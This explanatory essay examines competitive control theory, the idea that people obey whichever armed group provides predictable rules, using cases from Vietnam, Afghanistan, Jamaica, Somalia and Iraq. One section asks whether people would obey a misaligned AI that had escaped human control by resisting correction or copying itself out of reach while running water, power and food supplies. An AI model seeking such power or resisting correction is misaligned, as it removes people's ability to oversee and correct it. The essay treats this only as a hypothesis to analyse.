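# Competitive control theory: do people obey whoever provides predictable order, and would they obey an AI that did?

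## Where the idea comes from and why it is asked about AI

Competitive control theory tries to explain how armed groups come to rule civilians in places where a government is weak, absent or under attack. In *Out of the Mountains* (2013), David Kilcullen proposed that people in such places tend to go along with whichever armed group they think can best provide predictable rules that keep them safe if they follow them. The group may be a government, an insurgent movement, a militia or a street gang, and people may obey its rules even if they dislike it. Kilcullen, an Australian former soldier who became an adviser to the American government, illustrated the theory with cases from Afghanistan, Somalia, Jamaica and elsewhere. His reasoning also raises the question of whether people would obey an AI system that had escaped human control but kept essential services running.

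### Insurgency as a contest to govern

An insurgency is an organised attempt to take over the government of a country or region by force while drawing its inhabitants into the cause. Tal Tovy's *Warfare against Insurgencies* (2017) describes insurgents as starting with guerrilla tactics (raids and ambushes by small groups that avoid open battle), and sometimes terrorism, while trying to persuade local people that their cause is just. Tomes (2004) describes their aim as overthrowing the established authority and replacing it with another regime. This aim distinguishes them from bandits, who may use the same tactics but don't need to replace the government.

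Insurgents usually start with fewer soldiers and worse weapons than the state, and they live among civilians. They need those civilians to provide food, money, recruits and news of the army's movements and, most of all, not to inform on them. The government wants much the same from these households, which cannot easily satisfy both sides. A farmer who tells the army where a bomb is buried has informed on the people who buried it. Each side therefore tries to set the rules the farmer lives by, including who collects taxes, settles land disputes and punishes thieves.

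Governments have learned to compete in the same way. In the 2000s, counterinsurgency, the effort to defeat an insurgency, expanded well beyond hunting fighters. *The Washington Diplomat* reported in *US Takes Page From Kilcullen's Counterinsurgency Handbook* that the principles Kilcullen pressed on American forces included protecting civilians and raising the local government's legitimacy. Legitimacy here means people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, whether or not the ruler deserves it.

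### Deioces, the judge who became king

The idea that a person might gain power by being reliably fair is far older than modern insurgency. In the *Histories* (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920), Herodotus explains how the Medes, who lived in what is now western Iran, came to have a king. After they threw off Assyrian rule, they had no ruler of their own, and lawlessness was common across their scattered towns. Deioces, a clever man of some standing in one of these towns, wanted to be king. Herodotus says this was why he judged honestly and practised justice more zealously than anyone else.

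Deioces' townsmen chose him as their judge. People from other towns, who had suffered from unjust decisions, heard that he judged according to the truth and brought him their own cases, until they would accept no other arbitrator. He then stopped judging, saying that he gained nothing by neglecting his own business to spend all day on his neighbours' quarrels. Robbery and disorder increased, and the Medes met to discuss what to do. They persuaded themselves to have a king so that they could get on with their work in peace, and they chose Deioces. Herodotus suspected that the main speakers at the meeting were Deioces' friends.

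As king, Deioces had people send in their pleas in writing and sent back his verdicts. He punished violence severely and kept spies and eavesdroppers throughout his domain. Herodotus says he reigned for fifty-three years.

Herodotus wrote some two centuries after these events, and his story is poor evidence for what happened among the Medes, but the order of its steps is useful. People went to Deioces freely at first, because he offered something better than the other judges did. By the time he withdrew, they had given up on every other judge, so his refusal to continue hurt them more than his absence would have at the start. The litigants got fair verdicts from him even though he was scheming to rule them. Herodotus mentions no soldiers at this stage, which makes the story an imperfect precedent for Kilcullen's theory about armed groups.

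### Bernard Fall and the out-administered state

The modern vocabulary comes from Bernard Fall, a political scientist who studied the wars in Vietnam. The Modern War Institute's *The Overlooked Irregular Warfare Expert the Pentagon Should Study Today*, an essay by the historian Nathaniel Moir, traces Fall's thinking to his youth. Fall came from a Jewish family in Vienna and moved to France in 1938. The Gestapo murdered his father, the occupiers deported his mother to Auschwitz, and at seventeen he joined the French Resistance. His unit targeted collaborators, and he later explained that killing them and key local leaders cut the occupying forces off from the population. In 1953 he spent ten months in French Indochina studying the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting the French. A landmine killed him in February 1967 while he was with a US Marine patrol near Hue.

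Fall (1965) set out his view most compactly in *The Theory and Practice of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency*, a lecture he gave at the US Naval War College in December 1964, which the college's journal printed the following April. He offered the formula RW = G + P, meaning that revolutionary warfare equals guerrilla warfare plus political action. He remarked that every infantry lieutenant learned to fight small wars, and argued that Western armies therefore understood the guerrilla part but failed to grasp the political action.

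Fall's best-known phrase comes from a passage about Europe under German occupation. He argued that the French and Norwegian undergrounds had no hope of destroying the German army and instead used small-war tactics "to establish a competitive system of control over the population." This meant killing some of the occupiers and, above all, compatriots who collaborated. Fall considered the killing a minor part of the work, less important than politics, ideology and administration.

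Fall used "competitive" to mean that two authorities claimed the same people at the same time. In Vietnam the second authority had its own offices and ranks, from the village up to large regional commands. Fall called this shadow government parallel hierarchies. He said that a country undergoing subversion "is not being outfought; it is being out-administered," a line that soldiers still repeat.

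*The War*, a *Time* magazine article from the years of American escalation, describes what this looked like in a village. Agents of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, first found out what the villagers complained about. If the headman was corrupt, they shot him, and if people wanted land, they redistributed it. Government soldiers, meanwhile, often stole pigs and chickens as they passed through. Better administration in Fall's sense could therefore include murder, and the insurgents who addressed the villagers' complaints also threatened them.

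Fall's cases do not support his slogan as a complete account of how insurgents win. Allied armies defeated Germany, so the French and Norwegian undergrounds never had to win by governing alone. In Indochina, the Viet Minh built regular infantry divisions and beat the French in open battle at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Fall knew this and wrote a book about the battle. In *Bernard Fall*, an essay for the US Army War College's online journal *War Room*, Frank Jones explains that Fall believed rebels facing a well-trained Western army had to move from guerrilla warfare to large operations. Control of the villages gave them the recruits, taxes and rice to make that move, but did not by itself expel an army.

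### Kilcullen's extension to gangs and militias

Kilcullen came to Fall's work as a practitioner. He had taught ambush tactics at the British Army's infantry school in the 1990s and served as a peacekeeper in Cyprus and East Timor. His 2000 doctoral dissertation drew on long periods living among guerrillas, militias and villagers in Indonesia, New Guinea and East Timor. He then worked on loan to the US State Department as chief strategist in its counterterrorism office, and in 2007 he helped General David Petraeus plan the "surge" of American troops in Iraq. His theory therefore comes from someone who spent years on the government's side of these wars. He found Fall persuasive partly because Fall had instead fought as an insurgent.

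In *Out of the Mountains*, Kilcullen wanted to understand how armed groups outside the state try to control populations, and how those populations manipulate the groups in return. He thought existing counterinsurgency theory was the best available, but he wanted to go beyond it because it was a poor fit for the crowded coastal cities of poor countries, where he expected future conflict. A single organisation in those cities might smuggle drugs, run a neighbourhood and fight the army. In an interview with Octavian Manea, *Future of Warfare in a Post-COIN Conflict Climate* (2013), Kilcullen complained that analysts had confused themselves by trying to separate crime from insurgency, and said he wanted one explanation that would work equally well for a gang, a militia and a rebel army.

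This departed from Fall, whose formula included a "P" for the pursuit of an ideology or a political system. A drug gang may have neither, so Kilcullen kept the competition for control but did not require a cause. Manea, recalling that Kilcullen had written about Deioces in an earlier book, asked why gangs should find it profitable to provide order. Kilcullen answered with the example of Tivoli Gardens, a district of Kingston in Jamaica. He told Manea that calling the group that ran it a drug-trafficking organisation ignored 95 per cent of what it did. The group also settled disputes, gave out jobs and housing, and dealt with the government on the residents' behalf. He pointed out that its members had few other openings, since they lacked legal work and political influence.

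Kilcullen opens his chapter on the theory by quoting a resident of Rocinha, a large favela, or informal settlement, in Rio de Janeiro. The resident recalled that the police never came, so the drug gang made the rules, which banned stealing, raping and killing inside the favela. The gang also gave food to the poorest families, built community centres and had simple roads paved. "I wouldn't say people were happy about it, but they accepted it," the resident wrote, and asked what else they could have done.

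That is one person's memory of childhood, and the writer admits to being unsure of the details, so it cannot establish how most people in Rocinha felt. But it describes an attitude that the usual talk of "winning hearts and minds" leaves out, in which people go along with a ruler without being won over. Kilcullen thought a feeling of safety could produce this attitude even towards a group people found noxious. He called the theory as a whole a start and not the final answer.

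His main rural example is the Taliban. The movement began among religious students and their teachers around Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, who had fought the Soviet army in the 1980s and took up arms again in 1994 against warlords who were robbing and raping the local population. They captured Kabul in 1996 and governed most of the country until the American-led invasion of October 2001 drove them from power. For the next twenty years they fought as insurgents against the new government and the foreign troops who supported it, with havens across the border in Pakistan. They also ran a shadow government. Kilcullen describes how, by around 2011, a district might have a Taliban governor, a finance officer, a military commander and a religious judge, whose court competed with the state's. Goodhand (2014) notes that Kilcullen called the Taliban an armed "rule of law movement". The Taliban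 took Kabul again in August 2021, as the last American forces were leaving.

### The question about AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals or behaviour differ from what the people who built or deployed it intended. If those people can still correct the system or switch it off, they can try to repair the fault. Loss of control means they no longer can, perhaps because the system resists correction, has copied itself beyond their reach, or has too much depending on it. Loss of control need not resemble a war. A system, or a group of systems, might hold power against the will of the humans responsible for it while running the electricity grid, the water pumps and food distribution. This report calls that an AI ruler. Would people obey an AI ruler that kept water, power and food flowing?

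Kilcullen did not write his theory about AI, but it gives a reason to take seriously the idea that people would obey one. An AI ruler with no cause that humans share should find few followers if people follow armed groups because they love the cause. But if they follow because the rules are dependable and the alternative is chaos, a ruler's motives may matter to them about as little as Deioces' motives mattered to the Medes. A family that needs clean water this week has reason to follow the supplier's rules, whatever it thinks of the supplier. This would be the kind of obedience seen in Rocinha, and it might be enough to keep an AI ruler in place.

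There are also reasons to doubt that the theory would apply to an AI. Deioces was a neighbour, and many of the gang members in Rocinha had grown up there. The Taliban's judges came from the districts where they worked and drew on a religious standing that mullahs had held long before the war. No AI has ever ruled a population, so nobody can observe directly how much of these rulers' success came from the order they provided and how much from being familiar and human. The available evidence concerns human rulers, and anyone who applies it to an AI has to show that the same causes would still operate. Kilcullen also requires that the ruler be able to punish and protect people, not just supply services such as electricity. Despite his leverage, Deioces wanted something that only the Medes could give him, while an AI ruler might want nothing from the people it supplied.

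## What the theory of competitive control says

Kilcullen's theory applies to irregular conflicts, in which at least one side is an armed group outside the state. He argued that the local armed actor people judge "best able to establish a predictable, consistent, wide-spectrum normative system of control" is the one "most likely to dominate that population and its residential area". He defined some of these terms carefully but barely defined others.

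### The parts of the proposition

A normative system is a set of rules with consequences for keeping or breaking them. The rules define a range of safe behaviour, and anyone who goes outside it takes a risk. Every system has an owner that sets the rules, rewards people who keep them and punishes those who don't. The owner needs weapons to enforce its rules and to fight off any group that wants its place. Kilcullen also thinks the owner must be a group, because no single person can regulate behaviour across a whole district.

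"Predictable" and "consistent" are close in meaning but not the same. Rules are predictable when people know them and can foresee the consequences of breaking them. Enforcement is consistent when the same act brings the same consequence, whoever commits it. A militia that always lets its commanders' cousins go free is predictable but not consistent. "Wide-spectrum" refers to the ruler's means, which should include persuasion and public services as well as force.

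The word "perceives", which is also in the original sentence, means that the theory depends on the population's judgement, which can be wrong. A group may keep control because of a reputation it no longer deserves. People also judge a group against its rivals, so a bad ruler can win if the others are worse.

"Dominate" is the least precisely defined term. A few pages after the proposition, Kilcullen writes that an owner becomes dominant "precisely to the extent" that people abide by its rules, so domination means compliance. But he also writes that people who would otherwise dislike a group come to support it because of the order it creates. A 2013 review of the book in Diplomatic Courier used this second sense when it described future irregular wars as contests for a population's support. Compliance is the safer reading, because a family can keep a gang's curfew for years while hoping that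 someone will arrest the gang.

Compliance of this kind rests on the feeling of safety that dependable rules give people, which Kilcullen says "trumps everything" in a dangerous place.

### Persuasion, administration and coercion

Kilcullen places a ruler's means of control on a spectrum from persuasion to coercion, with administration in the middle. Persuasion includes propaganda, ideology, appeals to a shared identity and pressure from neighbours, though he thinks feeling secure often persuades people more than any of these. Administration includes courts, mediation and essential services, which make the rules easier to follow and give people something in return for following them. Coercion ranges from fines and confiscation through exile and prison to death.

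He compares the arrangement to a fish trap that his soldiers and their local partners made on an island off New Guinea. Each strand is flimsy, and a fish easily brushes past them on its way to the bait, but the strands are woven together so that the fish can't back out.

Coercion supports everything else in this scheme, since a court can't settle disputes if people can ignore its verdicts. But Kilcullen argues that a group that relies on coercion alone is brittle, and his example is al-Qaeda in Iraq. Early in the Iraq war, the group moved into Sunni Muslim neighbourhoods, banned smoking and music, and enforced its bans with mutilation and murder. It provided no real services, but it made itself seem necessary by killing Shia Muslims to provoke revenge attacks on Sunnis and then posing as the Sunnis' protector. Sunni communities revolted repeatedly, and each time the group slaughtered the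 leaders. The uprising that began in 2006, at least the fifth by Kilcullen's count, succeeded because additional American troops stayed in the towns and could protect people from reprisals. Once people believed they could survive a revolt, the group had no other way to keep them obedient.

The case fits Kilcullen's argument less neatly than he suggests. The arrival of a stronger army can explain why the last revolt succeeded, but al-Qaeda in Iraq's lack of services cannot, because the group also offered people nothing during the revolts that failed. The lack of services may still explain why it could not win people back afterwards. The defeat was also temporary, as the group's survivors rebuilt the organisation, renamed it Islamic State and captured Mosul in 2014, a year after his book came out.

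Kilcullen thinks goodwill without force does no better. Some foreign contingents in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on aid projects and friendly relations. He says this may seem to work until a rival group puts a gun to a community leader's head and asks whom he supports now.

Kilcullen's model of a broad ruler is Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that runs schools, clinics, a television channel and a political party alongside its army. In 2006 it fought a 34-day war with Israel, which its construction arm estimated had destroyed or damaged 15,000 properties. Within a day of the ceasefire, the construction arm had survey teams in Beirut's ruined suburbs, and it soon began paying compensation and helping people rebuild. Kilcullen argues that Hezbollah came out of the war politically stronger because its administration made up for its military losses. But a wide range of means may partly be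 a sign of wealth, since a group with a rich patron can afford both clinics and rockets. The journalist Robert Fisk, whom Kilcullen quotes, reported that Hezbollah was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reconstruction, most of it almost certainly from Iran.

### The rules of the road

Kilcullen uses the example of driving in a large city to show that normative systems also exist outside war zones. Around 33,000 people died on American roads in 2010, yet people still put their families in cars every day because they expect other drivers to keep to their own side and stop at red lights. That expectation depends on the same range of means that an armed group uses. Advertisements warn people about speeding, road signs and lane markings make the rules easy to follow, and the police, courts and prisons deal with offenders.

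His boldest claim from this comparison is that people feel safe because someone publishes the rules and enforces them reliably, and that the content of the rules and the popularity of the enforcers matter much less. A driver can dislike the police and think the speed limit absurd while relying on both. He writes that a government's popularity is "completely irrelevant" as long as enforcement is dependable.

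Breekveldt and Kitzen (2021), in *Control from the ground up*, retell a story that supports his point about popularity. An American information campaign in Afghanistan tried to reduce roadside bombings by showing soldiers at home with their families. Afghans came to think better of the soldiers, but the bombings increased. The campaign team concluded that the pictures had also shown how rich America was, and that people who made and moved bombs for pay had worked harder to earn the money to emigrate there. This is one anecdote, and other things could have caused the increase, but it is a reason not to assume that people who like an army will stop helping to attack it.

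Kilcullen understates how much the content of rules matters. He reprints an edict that the Taliban issued in December 1996, soon after capturing Kabul, which prohibited music, kite-flying, beard-shaving, keeping pigeons and a dozen other things. He argues that after years of civil war the list reassured people, regardless of what it prohibited, because it told them how to be safe. But the edict also ordered the punishment of husbands whose wives dressed wrongly or washed clothes in the city's streams, so a man's safety could depend on what someone else did. A tailor who made women's clothes could obey only by giving up that work, and consistent enforcement did little to reassure the tailor because it made that loss certain. Reliable enforcement can make rules attractive only if most people can bear to live under them. Kilcullen could accept this condition and keep most of his theory.

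Traffic also differs from war in ways that weaken the comparison. All drivers gain when everyone keeps to the same side of the road, so most would keep doing it if the police disappeared for a day. People don't gain in the same way from paying a gang protection money. The analogy helps explain why people value order, but it leaves out competition, because a city has only one set of traffic rules and no rival force punishes drivers for following them.

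### Tivoli Gardens and Mogadishu

Tivoli Gardens did have competing authorities. It was one of Kingston's "garrison" communities, poor districts where Jamaica's political parties had sponsored gangs to deliver votes. The gangs later found their own income by extorting money from Jamaican emigrants with threats against relatives still at home, and in the 1980s they moved into the cocaine trade. Christopher Coke became the don, or local boss, of Tivoli Gardens after his father died in 1992.

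Residents called the arrangement "the System". According to an account of testimony at Coke's trial that Kilcullen quotes, people took their complaints to Coke instead of the police. Coke listened to both sides, decided who was in the wrong and had his gunmen impose a penalty. He got government contracts for cleaning streets and fixing roads, gave the jobs to residents and kept part of their wages for the System. That money bought guns, but it also paid for residents' food, medical care and school supplies, and for free concerts.

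Dons enforced the rules on their own men too. Kilcullen takes an example from Christopher Charles and Orville Beckford, who studied justice in the garrisons. In another district, Eastern St Andrew, a gunman demanded money from a popular shopkeeper. The shopkeeper refused because the don had forbidden his men to target traders who helped the community, and the gunman killed him. The don sent the rest of the gang after the killer, and they chased him through the streets and shot him dead. Kilcullen thinks this showed that nobody was above the rules. Charles and Beckford add that a don who looked soft risked being overthrown by his own gunmen. Keeping the rules still did not guarantee safety, because the gang also burned down the house of one of the killer's relatives, and nothing in the story suggests that the relative had broken a rule.

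In 2010, after the United States pressed for Coke's extradition, his supporters fortified Tivoli Gardens. Jamaican forces killed about seventy civilians while retaking it. Kilcullen credits the System with Coke's ability to rally residents. But the area's gang also had party patronage and drug money, and Jamaican gangs reserved their harshest punishments for informers and people who changed political sides. Any of these could have produced much of the obedience, and Kilcullen does not separate their effects from those of predictable rules.

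Kilcullen uses Mogadishu as his example of order without a government. He told Manea that when the Somali state collapsed in 1991, armed groups took over the capital and kept its systems working, which allowed them to dominate the population. The Somali shilling remained in use for the next twenty years without a central bank. Contrary to the usual account of the collapse, he argues that migrants settled over three decades in informal districts that armed groups came to control, and that the state fell because it had already lost the city.

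This is good evidence that order can outlast a state, but weaker evidence about who wins a competition to provide it. In the same interview with Manea, he credits the community with inventing the market system that helped it cope with the collapse, so the armed groups did not create all of the order. He also does not compare the groups to see whether people obeyed the one with the most dependable rules. Many of Mogadishu's militias were clan-based, and people may simply have stayed with their own clan's.

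### Two rulers in one district

Suppose that Ruler A harms 2 per cent of the households that obey it and 40 per cent of those that disobey, while Ruler B harms 10 per cent of households whether or not they obey. Obeying A lowers a household's risk of harm by 38 percentage points, but obeying B does not lower it at all. A frightened family therefore has good reason to learn A's rules but not B's.

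The incentive to obey is the difference between the two risks. If A harmed 12 per cent of the obedient and 50 per cent of the disobedient, everyone would be worse off, but the incentive would still be 38 percentage points. A ruler can therefore be very cruel while providing order in Kilcullen's sense.

Now suppose that both rulers operate in the same district and the risks they pose add up. As long as B strikes at random, it adds 10 points to everyone's risk and gives nobody a reason to change sides. Then B starts punishing households for obeying A and leaves the others alone.

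| What B does | Risk for households that obey A | Risk for households that disobey A | Net incentive to obey A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms 10% of all households | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| Harms 30% of those that obey A and nobody else | 32% | 40% | 8 points |
| Harms 45% of those that obey A and nobody else | 47% | 40% | −7 points |

A enforces the same clear rules equally reliably in every row, but by the last row a household is safer disobeying it. The incentive to obey A disappears once B harms 38 per cent of A's followers, because that risk equals the risk that obeying A removes. A ruler therefore has to protect people from its rivals as well as be predictable. B, meanwhile, is no longer arbitrary, because it now has its own rule against obeying A.

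Kilcullen also argues that if a gang will kill people for leaving, while the police will only offer benefits to win them back, people will stay with the gang.

The arithmetic leaves out wages, court verdicts, beliefs and the possibility of secretly obeying both rulers. It also assumes that households know the percentages, but real families have to guess them from what has happened to their neighbours, which is why the theory refers to what people perceive.

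### Predictions and possible counter-evidence

Kilcullen does not set out a list of tests, but his claims imply several:

- **Reliable rules should win compliance.** If two groups have similar forces, people should come to obey the one whose rules they consider more dependable. It would count against the theory if they regularly obeyed the other one.
- **Arbitrary violence should weaken a ruler's hold.** A group that starts harming people who keep its rules should lose compliance, even if it becomes more violent overall. Groups that stayed arbitrary and kept control for just as long as their rivals would be evidence against this.
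- **Groups with a wide range of means should recover better from defeat.** Courts and services should help a beaten group to return. If recoveries depended only on foreign money or a safe haven across a border, the range of means would not be the explanation.
- **Unpopular rules should work nearly as well as popular ones.** Where enforcement is equally reliable, people should obey both. Widespread defiance of the unpopular rules alone would show that content matters more than Kilcullen allows.
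- **The pattern should hold for gangs and governments as well as rebels.** A result that held only for insurgents would count against the theory's claim to cover all three.

Because the proposition includes the word "likely," a single exception would not refute it. Only a comparison across many places could count heavily for or against it.

### Is the theory circular?

The theory would be circular if a group's ability to establish control meant only its success in controlling people. Kilcullen invites this objection by defining dominance as the extent to which people abide by a group's rules. An observer who also judges the quality of a normative system by how many people abide by it is using the same measure for the cause and the effect.

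Kilcullen's suggestions for measurement do not remove the difficulty. To compare governments with armed groups, he recommends a scheme by the political scientist Joel Migdal, who looked at how far an organisation can penetrate society, regulate behaviour, extract resources and use them. This is better than counting public buildings. American officers described a school in the Afghan village of Chawni where the government supplied the money and books, but the Taliban dictated what the teachers taught in a letter posted on the wall. Anyone counting schools would have concluded that the government had control there. But regulating behaviour is the outcome that the theory is supposed to explain, so it cannot also be used to measure the cause.

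The best reply to the charge that the proposition is empty is to measure predictability separately from obedience, and earlier. Researchers could ask residents which group punishes only people who break its rules, and count how often each group harms people who have kept them. A year later, they could find out whose rules people were following. People might not be obeying the most predictable group, so the proposition could turn out to be false.

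Military strength is a harder problem because it could produce both the order and the obedience. A group with more gunmen can enforce its rules more reliably and frighten more people into obeying, so order may have no effect of its own. Kilcullen himself relies on the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas's finding that support tends to follow strength. To separate the effects of order and strength, researchers would need to compare rivals of similar strength that ruled differently, or study a group that changed how it ruled while its forces stayed the same.

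### What the critics say

The most hostile criticism concerns the theory's origins. In *Pacifying Urban Insurrections*, Khalili objects that Kilcullen gathered his evidence on military operations or under contract to American and international agencies, and calls his case studies, including the Jamaican one, simplistic. The worry about how he gathered evidence is reasonable, because people may be guarded with a visitor who arrives alongside an army. It applies less to his account of the garrisons, which draws on Charles and Beckford's research and on court testimony. Other researchers can also test his claims with evidence he did not collect.

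Khalili also complains that Kilcullen lumps very different organisations together. He applies the same principles to Somali militias, the Sicilian Mafia, a football club, al-Qaeda in Iraq and governments. Kilcullen can answer that he claims only a shared mechanism, and that these organisations may all control people through rules and penalties even though they have different aims. That answer is useful only if the mechanism leads to predictions that could prove false for each organisation.

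Another criticism is that competitive control restates existing American military doctrine. Khalili cites a 2006 article in which Kilcullen had already told officers that people's calculated self-interest mattered more than their emotions. If so, the theory is less original than it looks, but it could still be correct. It has not settled the subject, though. In *Understanding Territorial Control and Governance in Marginalised Urban Communities*, Barker Flores (2025) wrote that scholars still lacked an overarching theory of why armed groups' control varies between marginalised urban communities.

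Breekveldt and Kitzen, who developed their ideas for use by the Dutch armed forces, accept much of the theory and try to correct it. They point out that every community already has rules, so an armed actor usually alters an existing system and does not have to establish a new one. Kilcullen can easily accept this point, because he describes the Taliban taking over a network of village mullahs that existed before the war and counts kinship and local ties among the systems that control people.

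They also object to treating civilians as a prize for two armed sides to fight over. Kilcullen agrees, and much of his chapter describes civilians manipulating armed groups. In 2008 he met Mullah Abdul Salaam, a tribal leader from Helmand in southern Afghanistan, who had fought for the Taliban, gone over to the government, rejoined the Taliban and then changed sides again. "I'm just trying to take care of my people," Salaam told him, adding that he might find the Taliban the better choice again. The formal proposition explains little about someone like Salaam, who bargained with every armed actor in the district and submitted to none for long.

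The objection that requires a change to the theory concerns the word "dominate". Breekveldt and Kitzen argue that an actor's control varies with what it wants people to do. A government may persuade villagers to register as voters but be unable to get them to inform on insurgents, and the same villagers may pay the insurgents' tax. Who dominates the village therefore depends on which act is meant.

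## Obeying, helping, needing and approving are different things

In ordinary speech, a shopkeeper who pays a gang's weekly tax, a boy who keeps watch for its gunmen and a widow who thinks its boss is the rightful head of the district all "side with" the gang, though the shopkeeper obeys it, the boy helps it and the widow approves of it. Kilcullen blurs these differences when he switches between saying that people obey a group and saying that they support it. People can follow a ruler's directions even if very few of them would help it if it were in trouble.

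### Four terms and how to observe them

Compliance means doing what a ruler's rules require, for whatever reason. It is the easiest of the four to observe, because anyone can see whether people pay a tax or stay indoors after curfew, but observers can infer little from it about why people do so.

Collaboration means actively helping a ruler, for example by informing on its enemies or hiding its fighters. A ruler needs compliance from nearly everyone but collaboration from only a few. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2006) reports that the Viet Cong were satisfied with one or two secret helpers in a South Vietnamese hamlet that the government controlled. It also cites an estimate that only about 5 per cent of a population gives active support in such conflicts. Even active help does not prove enthusiasm. A Kurdish villager who joined a government militia in Turkey said that men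 who declined had their homes burned down.

People have a vested interest in a ruler's survival if they would lose something should the ruler fall, whether or not they approve of the ruler. A vested interest is a reason for acting, while compliance and collaboration are actions. It is clearest when people who have one take risks to save a ruler in danger. In 1778 the Earl of Carlisle, a British envoy to the rebelling American colonies, wrote that Britain's only friends there were people "absolutely ruined for us". Those who had lost everything by backing the Crown could hope to recover it only if the Crown won.

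Legitimacy, people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, is also a reason and is the hardest of the four to observe. One sign of it is that people keep the rules when nobody is watching and they would gain by breaking them. What people say in private can also be evidence. Kalyvas cites letters that officials of France's collaborationist Vichy government opened in the Montpellier region in December 1943. Of 4,352 letters that mentioned acts the government classed as terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. But some writers may have guessed that censors would read their letters, and a person could dislike the resistance without thinking Vichy had a right to govern.

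Being grateful for services is different from believing that the provider is legitimate. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), the political scientist Margaret Levi writes that legitimacy resting only on goods and services is arguably not legitimacy at all. She notes that people in some Brazilian favelas trust the gangs more than the police, but that this trust does not settle whether they consider the gangs legitimate.

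People may also obey because of dependence, meaning that they cannot obtain something essential without a particular supplier.

### Kalyvas on control and collaboration

Kilcullen told Manea that he had taken Stathis Kalyvas's ideas about civil war, placed them within a theory of normative systems and applied them to other armed groups. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) ranks Kalyvas's book among the most influential contributions to conflict studies in recent decades.

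Kalyvas separates support as an attitude from support as behaviour. He quotes an American officer's account of Hiep Hoa, a South Vietnamese village where a rice farmer might spend midnight at a Communist rally, playing the part of an outraged peasant. The next morning the farmer might send the children to the government's new school and go to vote. The Viet Cong could report that 90 per cent of the villagers had actively backed the revolution, while the village chief could report that more than 95 per cent had voted, almost all for anti-Communist candidates. Both reports could be accurate about what the villagers did without showing what they wanted.

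Kalyvas's main claim is that the more control an armed group has over an area, the more people there collaborate with it and the less they help its rivals. A group has full control where its troops and officials can move safely day and night and its enemy's cannot. He uses "collaboration" more broadly than this report does, to include simply not betraying a group to its enemies, so some of his evidence is about compliance.

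Kalyvas describes a typical sequence. Insurgents take a village, whether by force or with local help, and people begin to cooperate with them. The army then drives the insurgents out, and people cooperate with the army even if they preferred the insurgents. If the army stays long enough, their preferences may change as well. Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other, but argues that as a war goes on, military strength matters more than what people wanted before it started.

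Control produces collaboration most obviously through fear, but Kalyvas lists six other ways. A group in control can protect people from its rival's reprisals, deliver benefits, and register and watch residents. It also looks like the probable winner, and after some years young people may see joining it as natural. Outsiders may also treat everyone in its territory as an enemy. During the Second World War, guerrillas on the Philippine island of Leyte assumed that everyone in the Japanese-held town of Tacloban was pro-Japanese, so the townspeople had good reason to fear the guerrillas.

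The most persuasive evidence that people can obey a government without approving of it comes from cases where attitudes and behaviour moved in opposite directions. During the Vietnam War, the South Vietnamese government and its American allies forced peasants out of contested areas and into camps on government territory. The removals turned many of them into Viet Cong sympathisers, yet most cooperated with the authorities, and the camps never became a serious security problem. Fear kept the evacuees quiet, and their need for the government's food may have done so too.

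Kalyvas also compares Mozambique and Tanzania, whose governments had both moved rural people into new villages that were equally unpopular. In Mozambique, thousands joined the RENAMO rebels, but only after RENAMO had shut the army out of their area. Tanzania had no rebel group to challenge the state, and the same grievance produced no insurgency. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

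His evidence for this claim is mostly examples like these, and he calls the record anecdotal himself. He draws on dozens of wars, but readers cannot tell how many contrary examples he left out. Statistical tests have mostly examined a related prediction about violence, as Kalyvas (2012) explains in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*. He expected groups to kill selected individuals most often where their control was strong but incomplete. A group with complete control has few traitors to kill, and one with very little control cannot find them because nobody dares to inform. American military data on Vietnamese hamlets fitted this pattern for the Viet Cong.

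A ruler with good enough intelligence may need little local collaboration to punish people. Gonzalo Vargas found that right-wing paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja could pick out individual targets even in neighbourhoods that guerrillas almost controlled. The paramilitaries got their information mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides, so they relied less on residents. Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel could also target individuals in areas largely controlled by Palestinian factions, and attributed this to Israel's much greater power and better information.

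### What a link between services and support shows

Suppose people in villages with rebel courts are more likely to inform for the rebels. The courts may have won them over. But rebels can hold court openly only where the army is unlikely to arrest the judge, and in those places it is also safer to inform for the rebels and more dangerous to inform for the army. Rebel control could explain both the courts and the informing. The rebels may also have opened their first courts where they already had supporters.

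According to Kalyvas, control determined rents in South Vietnam. The Viet Cong forced landlords to lower rents where they had control, while peasants who lived near main roads and military posts paid much more. His theory predicts that control would have increased collaboration even if rents had stayed high. Someone who compared rents with political support could therefore have found that low rents went with support for the Viet Cong and been misled into thinking that the low rents had caused it.

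Services may still have an effect. Kalyvas counts benefits among the ways control leads to collaboration. To measure the separate effect of services, researchers have to hold control constant, just as they have to hold military strength constant to test Kilcullen's theory. The same difficulty affects any estimate of what the Taliban's courts achieved.

### Why legitimacy makes rule cheaper

Levi calls it "quasi-voluntary compliance" when people do what the law requires because they have confidence in the government and feel obliged to obey. It is only "quasi" voluntary because the government can still punish anyone who refuses. Paying tax is the standard example. People pay willingly if they think the government keeps its promises, makes decisions fairly and catches those who don't pay. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) argues that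 the belief that others will not get away with evasion matters even more than a person's own fear of detection.

Levi describes three states of mind that can produce the same tax payment. People who consider the government untrustworthy and illegitimate pay only when coerced. Those who consider it trustworthy pay if it makes everyone else pay too. Those who consider it both trustworthy and legitimate pay without being coerced, whether or not it makes everyone else pay.

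A made-up example shows why the difference affects how much enforcement a ruler needs. A ruler charges 1,000 households $10 a month, takes $50 from any evader it investigates, and can investigate 100 evaders a month. If every household evades, each has a one-in-ten chance of losing $50. That is an average loss of $5, so evading costs less than paying the $10 tax. To prevent mass evasion through fear alone, the ruler would need to be able to investigate more than 200 households a month.

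Suppose instead that 700 households pay because they think they should. At most 300 will evade, and the same 100 investigations give each a one-in-three chance of losing $50. That is an average loss of about $17, so they have reason to pay too. The ruler could manage with just over 60 investigations a month instead of 200. But if the 700 are willing to pay only while others do, as in Levi's second case, a few visible evaders who go unpunished could undo this reduction.

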